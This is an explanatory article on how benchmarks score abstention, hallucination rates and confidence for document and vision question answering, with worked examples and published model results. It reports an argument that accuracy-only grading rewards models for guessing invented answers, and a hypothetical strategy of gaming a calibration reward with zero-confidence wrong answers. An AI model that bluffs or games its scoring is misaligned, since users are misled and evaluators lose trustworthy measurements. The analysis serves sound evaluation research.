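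"Generalized" probably refers to partial credit. Under the rules in the appendix to *MMLongBench-Doc* (2024), a text answer can earn a fraction of a point for resembling the reference, decimal numbers may be off by 1%, and a list with the wrong number of items gets zero. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) uses a later protocol for the same questions. In that protocol, a judge model marks NA either right or wrong, and lists earn an F1 for overlap, which is a third meaning of F1 in work on these questions. A model that finds four of five names, with no wrong ones, would get 0 under the old rule and 0.89 under the new one.

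The original scoring also separates two replies that many benchmarks would merge. GPT-4o extracts a short answer from each reply. It records "Not answerable" when the reply is that the document lacks the answer, and "Fail to answer" when the reply is only that the text is too small or blurry to read. "Fail to answer" does not match the key even when the question is unanswerable. This is a good rule for a document assistant, since a user who is told only that the text is illegible learns nothing about what the page contains.

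### Scoring questions in pairs

The multiple-choice benchmark MM-UPD pairs solvable questions with unsolvable variants, such as ones with the right option removed. Its "dual accuracy" gives a point only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and rejects the unsolvable one. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore gets 0.

Dual accuracy cannbe calculated from overall accuracies, so readers can't compare models on it when a paper publishes only those. Suppose each of the 20 unanswerable questions in the example is an altered copy of one of the answerable ones. B rejects 15 of the copies but fails on 24 of the 80 originals. If those 24 failures include the originals of all 15 copies, its dual accuracy is 0%. If it got all 15 originals right, its dual accuracy is 75%. If success on one question is unrelated to success on its partner, the expected figure is 70% ×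 75%, or about 53%.

Pairing gives strong evidence that a model detected the change. A model that answers "$4.8 million" for 2024 and NA for 2022 has probably used the column headings. But the score is strict, so a model that misreads $4.8 million as $4.3 million and correctly reports that 2022 is missing gets no credit, even though it was right both times about whether the page contained the answer.

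### Taking points off for wrong answers

All the measures so far treat a wrong answer and an NA to an answerable question as roughly equal failures, but a wrong answer is worse for someone copying figures into a tax return. CRAG-MM, a benchmark of questions about images, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the example, with every NA worth 0, A scores 64 − 36 = 28 points and B scores 56 − 13 = 43.

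Madhusudhan and colleagues credit Whitehead and colleagues (2022) with framing abstention in visual question answering as a choice of which questions to attempt. Whitehead and colleagues also made the penalty for wrong answers adjustable. In their measure, effective reliability, a right answer earns its accuracy (1 point, or a fraction if it is partly right), an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The final score is the average over all questions. CRAG-MM's scheme is the case c = 1, and c = 0 brings back the plain count of correct answers.

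C always scores 0, so it is a useful baseline. A model with a negative score has done worse, by the chosen standard, than one that answers NA to every question. A's total falls below zero when c exceeds 64/36, or about 1.8, and B's when c exceeds 56/13, or about 4.3.

An NA earns 0 whether or not it is justified, which is a drawback for document work. "Not answerable" saves an auditor a search if the file has no revenue for 2022, but if the figure is there, the reply sends the auditor looking for another source or leaves a gap in the audit. A benchmark could give a justified NA a point and keep the penalty for errors. B would then beat A at every value of c.

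### When answering is worth the risk

A penalty for wrong answers implies a confidence level below which a model should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) choose this level, t, first and derive the penalty from it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let q be the chance that the model's best answer is right. The expected score for answering is

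q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expression by 1 − t, which is positive, keeps its sign and simplifies it to q − t, so answering beats abstaining only if q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Conversely, a penalty of c sets the threshold at c/(1 + c).

Models A and B score the same when 64 − 36c = 56 − 13c, which gives c = 8/23 (about 0.35), or t = 8/31 (about 0.26). This value of t equals the success rate of A's extra attempts. A attempts 31 more questions than B and, on balance, gets 8 more right and 23 more wrong. The extra attempts are therefore worth making only for someone who would accept a 26% chance of being right.

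| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 56 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.26 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 28 | 43 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −80 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −260 | −61 | 0 |

C scores highest in the last row. B is right on 56 of the 69 questions it attempts, or 81%, so a user who needs 90% reliability is better off without its answers. This doesn't necessarily make B a poor model, because it might have been able to pick out a smaller set of questions to answer with 95% confidence if its instructions had said how heavily errors would be penalized.

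Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the prompt, as some exams with negative marking explain the rule to candidates. They argue that one model could then be best at every threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, there is an inherent trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, and no model can be best in general unless it is always right.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that search a collection of documents before answering, and deliberately doesn't tell them the scoring rule. It subtracts four points for each wrong answer, so a product should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The products receive only the questions because the aim is to measure how each one abstains as shipped. This is the right test for a buyer who cannot change the product's instructions, but it is an unfair test of what the underlying model can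 do if its developer had a different threshold in mind.

### Does accuracy-only scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why models invent answers. They call grading binary if every reply gets 1 or 0 and every abstention gets 0. Under such grading, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and they suspect that "I don't know" can score below a fair reply containing invented details.

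The argument is hard to fault mathematically, but it is less certain that it explains how real models behave. The incentive has to work through developers, who train models to do well on such tests or release the versions that score best. A survey of scoring rules shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often each invents an answer.

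The prompting results in the previous section are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. GPT-5 gave NA far more often when prompted to, so it could detect many gaps that it normally ignored. Training on binary tests would produce that pattern, but training on the preferences of people who like to get an answer would too.

Kalai and colleagues argue that giving a model the right document does not remove the reason to guess. They say that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to yield a confident answer, and that a model can still make mistakes in counting or calculation when it has the source.

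Kalai and colleagues think that adding separate hallucination tests would achieve little while most of the influential benchmarks still penalize abstention, because a developer who improves on the new tests may score lower on the others. They cite the 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain wide use. Their argument depends on which scores developers pay attention to, and that could change if customers started asking for hallucination results.

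The argument needs more adjustment for benchmarks that include unanswerable questions. If a justified NA earns a point, grading is no longer binary in Kalai and colleagues' sense, and abstaining can be the best choice. If u is the chance that the question is unanswerable and errors carry no penalty, NA has an expected score of u and an answer has an expected score of q, so NA is better when u is greater than q.

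On the example page, a model that finds no column for 2022 might put u at 95% and should reply NA. If the 2024 figure is blurred, the model may detect it but be unable to distinguish between $4.3, $4.8 and $4.9 million. Then u is close to zero and each guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than NA. Crediting NA therefore removes the reward for inventing figures that are clearly missing, but only a penalty for wrong answers can remove the reward for guessing at figures the model cannot read. With a penalty of c and a point for a justified NA, the model should answer only if q is greater than (u + c)/(1 + c). At c = 1 and u near zero, q must be above about one half.

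Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, but defend them as a practical improvement on right and wrong alone. Reading $4.8 million as $4.7 million gets the same penalty as reading it as $48 million. A reply such as "between 4 and 5 million, but the last digit is blurred" fits none of the categories, though it may be the most useful thing a model could write about a bad scan.

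### The share of unanswerable questions

The totals for A, B and C all depend on the 80/20 mix of questions. If the mix changes but each model keeps the same success rate on each kind of question, accuracy with NA credited changes as follows.

| Unanswerable share | Benchmark with about this share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | DocScope | 74.4% | 70.3% | 6.9% |
| 12.7% | DUDE | 69.8% | 70.6% | 12.7% |
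| 20.6% | MMLongBench-Doc | 63.5% | 71.0% | 20.6% |
| 50% | Madhusudhan and colleagues' benchmark | 40.0% | 72.5% | 50.0% |

A and B swap ranks when 11.8% of the questions are unanswerable. The models are the same in every row, but the one that never abstains ranks first with DocScope's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and last with an even mix, behind the program that never answers.

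The precision of NA is even more sensitive to the share of unanswerable questions. B gives NA on 75% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, whatever the share. With DocScope's share, only 22% of its NAs would be justified, because answerable questions are so common that false NAs outnumber justified ones even at this modest error rate. With an even mix, 79% would be justified. The penalty at which A and B tie also falls, from 0.64 with DocScope's share to 0.12 with an even mix.

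Benchmark builders choose the share of unanswerable questions for their own convenience, and no particular share is correct. MMLongBench-Doc, for instance, required its annotators to write at least two unanswerable questions for each financial report and at least one for each academic paper. An auditor who knows the accounts well will rarely ask for something that isn't there, while a member of the public searching a council's website may do so often. Separate accuracies for answerable and unanswerable questions let each of them calculate a total for their own mix, which they can't do from a published total alone.

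Even separate accuracies apply to new questions only if those resemble the ones tested. B's 75% may come from questions about a missing year, and B might do much worse when the user has confused two similar companies.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

The penalty for a wrong answer is a judgement about its consequences, so it can't be determined by testing models. Suppose a correct revenue figure saves an accountant ten minutes, and a wrong one causes, on average, an hour and a half of corrections later. The penalty is then 9, and the accountant should want answers only when they are more than 90% likely to be right. A journalist who saves the same ten minutes with a right answer, but checks every figure against the page, may lose only two minutes on a wrong one. The penalty is then 0.2 and the threshold about 17%, and A beats B.

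Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. They instead accept thresholds that are stated openly, even if somewhat arbitrary, so that developers know what they are being compared on. A benchmark could report the same model at several thresholds, as in the table of penalties above, so that readers can choose the row that suits them.

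Another way to avoid a fixed threshold is to ask the model how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models with a reward for being right, minus a penalty when the stated confidence doesn't match the result. A confident wrong answer loses more than a hesitant one, and a hesitant right answer loses something too. A model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, but they argue that a well-chosen formula removes the incentive. If the penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), this strategy scores exactly 0, while a model that is 60% sure of its best answer and reports 60% expects 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36.

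Using the same model, the accountant could then ignore every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, and the journalist every answer below 17%. This works only if the stated confidence can be trusted.

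## Hallucination rates, coverage and confidence

A hallucination rate is a count of errors divided by some total, and benchmarks use different totals. On the 100-question test in the previous section, Model A gave 36 wrong or invented answers and Model B gave 13. Depending on the total used, A's hallucination rate is either 36% or 100%, and B's is from 13% to 45%.

| Errors | Denominator | A | B |
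|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and invented answers | All questions | 36 of 100 (36%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |
| Wrong and invented answers | Attempted questions | 36 of 100 (36%) | 13 of 69 (19%) |
| Wrong and invented answers | Replies that were not correct | 36 of 36 (100%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Invented answers | Unanswerable questions | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

### Who uses which denominator

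*FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that search eight research papers to answer 93 questions about text, tables and images. It counts a reply as a hallucination if the reply asserts something but leaves out any part of the reference answer, and it never flags an abstention. Each question gets at most one flag, so the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that are flagged. If the reference answer is "red, green and blue", a reply of "red and green" earns two thirds of a point for correctness but still counts as a hallucination.

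*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) divides errors by attempted questions and calls the result risk. This is the usual measure in research on when a model should abstain, and it matches what a user experiences because it is the share of answers received that are wrong.

Replies that were not correct form the denominator in Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), *AA-Omniscience*, a text-only test from the company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions ask for facts from memory, without a source document, and the prompt tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. With i wrong answers, p partly correct ones and a abstentions, the hallucination rate is

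i / (i + p + a).

A partly correct answer, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8, adds to the denominator but does not count as an error. The test has no deliberately unanswerable questions, so every abstention is a missed answer. A document benchmark with justified NAs needs a rule for whether to count them in the denominator. The table above leaves them out because they are correct replies. Including B's 15 would cut its rate from 45% to 30%.

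Two studies of text documents, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), use the last denominator, unanswerable questions, and call the result a fabrication rate. Their questions are about either things that appear nowhere in the collection or details missing from a particular document. In the retrieval study, GLM-4.5 invented answers to 2.1% of these questions and Llama-3.1-70B to 38.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1 found more of the existing facts than Qwen3-235B (95.1% against 92.7%) but also invented answers to more of the unanswerable questions (17.3% against 15.5%).

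### How abstaining changes the rate

Suppose A starts replying NA to every second question, regardless of content, and its correct answers and errors are spread evenly. Alternatively, suppose A withholds 16 correct answers.

| | Right | Errors | NA | Errors over all | Errors over attempted | Errors over not correct | Invented over unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as tested | 64 | 36 | 0 | 36% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
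| A declines every second question | 32 | 18 | 50 | 18% | 36% | 31% | 50% |
| A withholds 16 right answers | 48 | 36 | 16 | 36% | 43% | 69% | 100% |

Declining every second question takes no knowledge or judgement, yet it at least halves every rate except errors over attempted questions. That rate falls only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the rest, and it rises if the model withholds its better answers. Extra abstention can't raise the other three rates. Even when A withholds right answers, its rate of errors over not-correct replies falls from 100% to 69%, because the false NAs enlarge the denominator.

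The same rate, errors divided by all replies that are not correct, can rise when a model improves. If B correctly answered the 16 questions it wrongly declined, it would have 72 right answers and the same 13 errors, but the rate would go from 45% to 100%.

*VisionTrap* (2025) includes unanswerable questions about images. LLaVA abstained on 96.7% of them and Gemini Flash on 60%, so LLaVA invented answers to about 3% and Gemini Flash to 40%. But LLaVA also abstained on 97.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 15% for Gemini Flash, so it behaved almost like a program that always prints NA.

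The Omniscience results show how much the denominators can differ for leading models. The table below includes two models from the 2025 edition and two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores (right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions). The column for attempted questions ignores partly correct answers.

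| Model | Edition | Right | Errors over all | Errors over attempted | Errors over not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |

GPT-5's and Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers are wrong about equally often, but GPT-5's official hallucination rate is three times as high because Haiku declined most of the questions it could not answer. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the October results and a hallucination rate near 69%, calculated only on the third of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest published rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

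Readers can easily mistake such a hallucination rate for a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item, defines the Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142% of answers. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions. The Decoder more sensibly interprets the 88% rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

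Publishing coverage, the share of questions attempted, next to the error rate removes much of the confusion. A has 100% coverage and a 36% error rate among its answers, while B has 69% coverage and a 19% error rate. If 20 of every 100 questions in a benchmark are unanswerable, a perfect model would attempt the other 80, so the goal is 80% coverage rather than 100%.

### Answering only above a threshold

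In selective prediction, a system assigns each answer a confidence score and shows only the answers whose score reaches a threshold. A high threshold gives few answers and, if the scores are reliable, few errors. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other for every possible threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who derived the best threshold for a given abstention penalty in 1970, and credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalizing the trade-off in 2010.

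A model that answers NA without giving confidence scores yields a single point on such a plot. B's point is 69% coverage and 19% risk, and A's is 100% and 36%. These points do not show which model better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and neither does a single NA rate per model, which is what the benchmark reported. If A's answers came with confidence scores, a user could drop the 31 with the lowest scores and bring A down to B's coverage. A's risk would then be between 7%, if all 31 were errors, and 52%, if all 31 were right, compared with B's 19%.

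A single threshold works only if confidence scores are comparable across questions. A model's 80% on a blurred digit must represent the same chance of being correct as its 80% on a chart, so it isn't enough for the model to rank two possible readings of the digit correctly.

### Five answers, two scores

The table below ranks five hypothetical answers by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the confidence threshold is just low enough to include that answer.

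| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.50 | No | 100% | 40% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes risk across all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. For a short list like this, it is the average of the risk column, 19.7%. It could range from 13%, if both errors came last, to 71%, if both came first. Random ordering would average 40%, the share of answers that are wrong.

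Even with perfect ranking, the AURC is above zero because the model still makes two errors at full coverage. A more accurate model can have a lower AURC than a less accurate one that ranks its answers better. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) separates ranking quality from accuracy by measuring how much of the possible improvement over random ordering a ranking achieves. A simple version of this ratio for the five answers is (40 − 19.7)/(40 − 13), or about 0.75. The paper also uses a generalized risk, which divides the errors at each threshold by the total number of questions and so equals coverage times risk. For B it is 13%.

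Users often start from the risk they can tolerate. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about video with sound, reports coverage at a given risk, which is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a set limit. In the example, this is 40% at a risk limit of 5% and 80% at a limit of 25%. Risk does not always rise with coverage. It is 33% at 60% coverage but falls to 25% at 80% coverage because the one added answer is correct.

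Calibration, a separate property, means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The calculation below puts the top three answers in one bin and the other two in another.

| Bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
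|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 0.883 | 0.667 | 0.217 | 3/5 | 0.13 |
| Bottom two | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 2/5 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.15, but it would be 0.37 with a separate bin for each answer. ECE figures from papers that use different bins are therefore not strictly comparable.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking. If the model gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because three out of five are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Conversely, dividing every confidence in the table by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking, so the AURC would stay the same. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of text models, reports a ranking score alongside ECE for this reason.

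ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 0.999 confidence on 2,000 questions about photographs but got 55.6% right, which makes its ECE about 0.44. On a different dataset, the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M got 92.2% right with confidence mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, and its ECE was 0.43. The two ECEs are nearly the same even though Qwen was far too confident and SmolVLM2 was not confident enough. Qwen's confidence is also no help in deciding when to abstain, because it is so nearly constant that practically any threshold accepts all its answers or none.

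An average can also hide a weakness on one kind of question. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about what two people discussing maps both understood. With both maps shown, the overall ECE was 0.174, but it was 0.094 when the correct answer was yes and 0.403 when it was no. Some of this gap comes from splitting items by their correct answer, because a model that leans towards yes will be right more often on the yes items. Still, a document benchmark could usefully report ECE separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, since a good average could otherwise hide invented answers given with high confidence.

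### DUDE's early attempt

In 2023, *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* reported ECE and AURC alongside its answer score, aiming to make both measures standard for document benchmarks. The paper argued that commercial document systems already use confidence to decide which files a person must check, while academic work rarely reported it.

DUDE's answer score gives partial credit for near matches in spelling. For ECE and AURC, an answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference is above 0.5, and ECE uses 100 bins with equal numbers of answers. An NA is scored like any other answer and has its own confidence, so the system can tell confident NAs from doubtful ones and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

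The models in the table were trained on DUDE. T5 reads only the text, T5-2D also receives each word's position, and HiVT5 uses page images as well. Input length is in tokens, the pieces of words a language model reads and writes. All scores are out of 100. Higher is better for the answer score, and lower is better for ECE and AURC.

| Model | Input length | Answer score | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
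| T5 base | 512 | 37.4 | 10.8 | 41.1 |
| T5 base | 8,192 | 41.8 | 17.3 | 49.5 |
| T5-2D large | 8,192 | 46.1 | 14.4 | 35.7 |
| HiVT5 | 20,480 | 23.1 | 11.9 | 54.4 |

Giving T5 base a longer input improved its answers but worsened both confidence measures. A company that sends doubtful cases to staff might well prefer the short-input version. HiVT5 has the second-best calibration (ECE) in the table but the worst answers and AURC, so choosing a model by ECE alone would be a mistake.

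When BigBird, an older text model, read one page at a time and kept the most confident answer, its answer score was close to its score when reading the pages together (29.4 against 30.7), but its ECE doubled from 25.1 to 50.8. A plausible explanation is that each extra page adds another chance of a confident wrong answer, and the system selects for confidence.

The comparison has no confidence results for ChatGPT or GPT-3, because the researchers realized only after running them that they could have asked the models how sure they were. With worked examples, GPT-3 had the second-best answer score on DUDE's closely annotated subset, just behind T5-2D large. All of these models are now long out of date. *Where is this coming from?* (2025) later reused DUDE's results and found that models whose answers were better grounded in the document tended to have lower ECE, except on one category of questions.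 This is a correlation across models, so it does not show that making a model cite its source would improve its calibration.

### Where confidence comes from

A risk-coverage curve needs a number for each answer, and there are four common ways to get one.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage or a rating, such as Madhusudhan and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale. This works with any model, but the ratings may be coarse. If a model gives 95% to most of its answers and a tenth of those are wrong, no threshold can bring the risk below 10% without rejecting them all. The rating may also reflect how easy the question sounds instead of how well the model read the page. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical images, proposes a useful check for any confidence score, which is to replace the image and see whether answers that stay the same receive lower confidence.

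An answer's token-probability score is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens. Longer answers tend to get lower scores (four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and eight give 0.43), so researchers often average over the length. Rodriguez and Rohrbach point out that some providers, such as OpenAI for its GPT-5 models, do not release these probabilities.

Another way to estimate confidence is to show the model its own answer, ask "Is the above answer correct?", and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Because the same model does the checking, it may repeat its original error, such as reading a smudged 3 as an 8.

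Self-consistency estimates confidence by having the model answer the same question several times with some randomness and taking the share of replies that match the most common one. If seven of ten replies are "$4.8 million", the confidence is 0.7. This needs no access to probabilities, but ten replies take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and the score can take only a few values. A program also has to recognize that "$4.8 million" and "4,800 thousand dollars" agree, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets full confidence.

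Welch and colleagues compared three of these methods on Qwen3-VL-8B but did not test stated percentages. The figures below are their ratio of achieved to possible improvement over random ordering, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each cell gives results for direct answers, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason, in that order.

| Test | Token probability | "Is this correct?" | Agreement among ten replies |
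|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.26 → 0.22 |
| Photographs and outside knowledge | 0.53 → 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.50 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.45 → 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.43 → 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.56 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.68 → 0.77 |

Token probability is a good measure of confidence when a model answers directly, but a poor one after it reasons. In visual mathematics, the version trained to reason was right more often than the original (80.3% against 63.6%), but its token probabilities were almost useless for telling which answers were right. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning settling the answer before the model writes it. For example, once a model has written that the 2024 column shows $4.1 million, it will give the answer "$4.1 million"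 a high probability whether or not it read the right column, so the probability measures agreement with the reasoning more than with the page.

To test their explanation, the researchers deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. On 3,900 questions about photographs, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Deleting the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least when the reasoning mentions the answer explicitly. Benchmarks that ask a model to explain itself before answering may well have the same problem.

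Welch and colleagues recommend using agreement among replies to measure confidence in models that reason. The table supports this for three of the four tests. On pet breeds, however, the value for agreement halved when the model reasoned, and asking the model whether its answer was correct worked better. None of the four tests is a document benchmark, so anyone who wants to set a confidence threshold for answers about annual reports should first compare the methods on similar files.

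### Confidence from the evidence itself

Rodriguez and Rohrbach compute a confidence score from the evidence a model shows. The model zooms in on parts of the image and returns those crops with its reasoning and answer. A small second model, Gemma 3 4B, estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits what the crops show. The score is a weighted sum of these three estimates. Because the second model uses only the visible output, it also works with closed models. The researchers trained it on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and applied it unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

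On V\* Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution photographs, o3 was right 85.9% of the time. With a risk limit of 5%, the evidence-based score allowed it to answer 23.1% of the questions. An untrained baseline that uses stated confidence and a selector trained only to predict correctness both allowed 0.0%. Results at such a strict limit depend on a few top-ranked answers. The difference is smaller across seven limits from 1% to 30%, where average coverage was 70.8% for the evidence-based score, 64.7% for the baseline and 61.0% for the selector.

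The advantage also varies with the images. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, which comes closest to document work because it includes diagrams and tables, Gemini 3 Pro had an average coverage of 32.3% with the evidence-based score and 34.7% with a selector that judged answers produced without any crops. At the 5% risk limit, however, the evidence-based score did better, with 12.2% coverage against 5.1%. On VizWiz, which consists of photographs taken by blind people, o3 could answer only 11.7% of the questions even with a risk limit of 20%, which allows one in five of its answers to be wrong.

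## How well vision-language models abstain

Given ordinary instructions, leading models from 2025 answered almost every question, even when the source did not contain the answer. Warning them about the consequences of errors made them decline many more unanswerable questions, sometimes with almost no loss of right answers. Stronger measures raised abstention further, but several also removed a large share of the right answers.

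### A warning compared with a second agent

MM-AQA, which Madhusudhan and colleagues presented in April 2026, is the closest of these experiments to the document task. It has 1,526 questions about long PDFs, adapted from MMLongBench-Doc, and 553 questions with images from MMMU, a university-level test of science, engineering and medicine. Slightly under half of each set is unanswerable because the researchers altered the page, the image or the question. In the example report, they might cover the revenue figure, hide the whole page, add a caption that contradicts the table, or ask about a year the report doesn't cover.

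Two vision-language models then checked every altered question. The researchers dropped a question if both models could still answer it with a justification, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. They list as a limitation that the checkers came from the same family as the models under test. If anything, this makes the test easier, because the check removes questions with gaps that such models tend to miss.

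Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were tested in three set-ups. The first prompt allowed a model to decline but did not encourage it. The second warned of consequences for wrong answers. In the third set-up, one agent answered and another either approved the answer or replaced it with "I don't know". The table gives results for documents, and its two-agent rows also include the warning. Right answers and false NA are shares of the 837 answerable questions, and justified NA is a share of the 689 unanswerable ones. False NA is calculated from the other published rates.

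| Set-up | Model | Right answers | Justified NA | False NA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 17.0% | 2% |
| Ordinary instructions | GPT-5 | 62.9% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Ordinary instructions | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2% | 3.6% | 1% |
| Warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 71.2% | 9% |
| Warning | GPT-5 | 61.2% | 53.5% | 7% |
| Warning | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.8% | 37.9% | 7% |
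| Warning and second agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.4% | 94.3% | 45% |
| Warning and second agent | GPT-5 | 57.3% | 74.5% | 21% |
| Warning and second agent | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.7% | 74.6% | 36% |

The warning worked better on documents than on exam-style questions. On documents, Sonnet's justified NAs rose by 54 points, while its right answers fell by less than three. Its false NAs rose by about eight points, so most of the extra false NAs must have replaced wrong answers. On exam-style questions, Sonnet's justified NAs rose from 1.2% to 41.7%. GPT-5's rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, while its right answers fell by 6.5 points.

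Madhusudhan and colleagues emphasize that no system exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions, but Sonnet with the warning fell only 0.4 points short on documents, well within the standard error of 1.7. A version of Sonnet that never abstained got 66.7% of the answerable questions right. Sonnet's failure to exceed 65% on both therefore mostly reflects its limited ability to read long files, and is weak evidence about whether accuracy and abstention conflict.

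The conflict is much clearer with the second agent. With it, Sonnet gave 19 fewer right answers per hundred answerable questions than with the warning alone, and 23 more justified NAs per hundred unanswerable ones. If a fifth of all questions are unanswerable, Sonnet would give about 15 fewer right answers and 5 more justified NAs per hundred questions.

The researchers suggest that using several agents is most worthwhile for documents. They compare Sonnet with a second agent, which had a Matthews correlation of 0.38 on documents, to a single model that reasons about the available evidence before answering, which had 0.28. But Sonnet alone reached 0.43 with its best combination of prompts, and GPT-5 and Qwen also did slightly better alone on documents. On the exam-style questions, the second agent raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.20 to 0.28. Allowing up to three rounds of revision usually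 worked no better than allowing one.

For comparison, the researchers estimate that a human expert would score about 0.83. They combined published human scores on MMMU with an assumed 98.5% success rate on unanswerable questions, and nobody took the test.

### Confidence does not always fall when evidence is missing

The confidence scores described in the previous section might also reveal when evidence is missing, and Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several of them on Sonnet. Each cell below gives correct answers on answerable questions, then justified NA answers on unanswerable ones.

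| Method | Documents | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on stated confidence | 60.0% / 76.6% | 60.7% / 5.5% |
| Reasoning about the evidence before answering | 46.4% / 82.8% | 64.3% / 62.8% |
| Threshold on the model's estimate that its answer is right | 35.1% / 84.7% | 29.3% / 84.9% |
| Majority among ten replies | 41.4% / 69.2% | 49.0% / 17.3% |

The thresholds were chosen on the test questions, so these results are best cases. Stated confidence works well as a signal for when to abstain on documents, but hardly at all on the exam-style questions, where Sonnet's stated confidence was about the same whether or not the image contained the information needed to answer.

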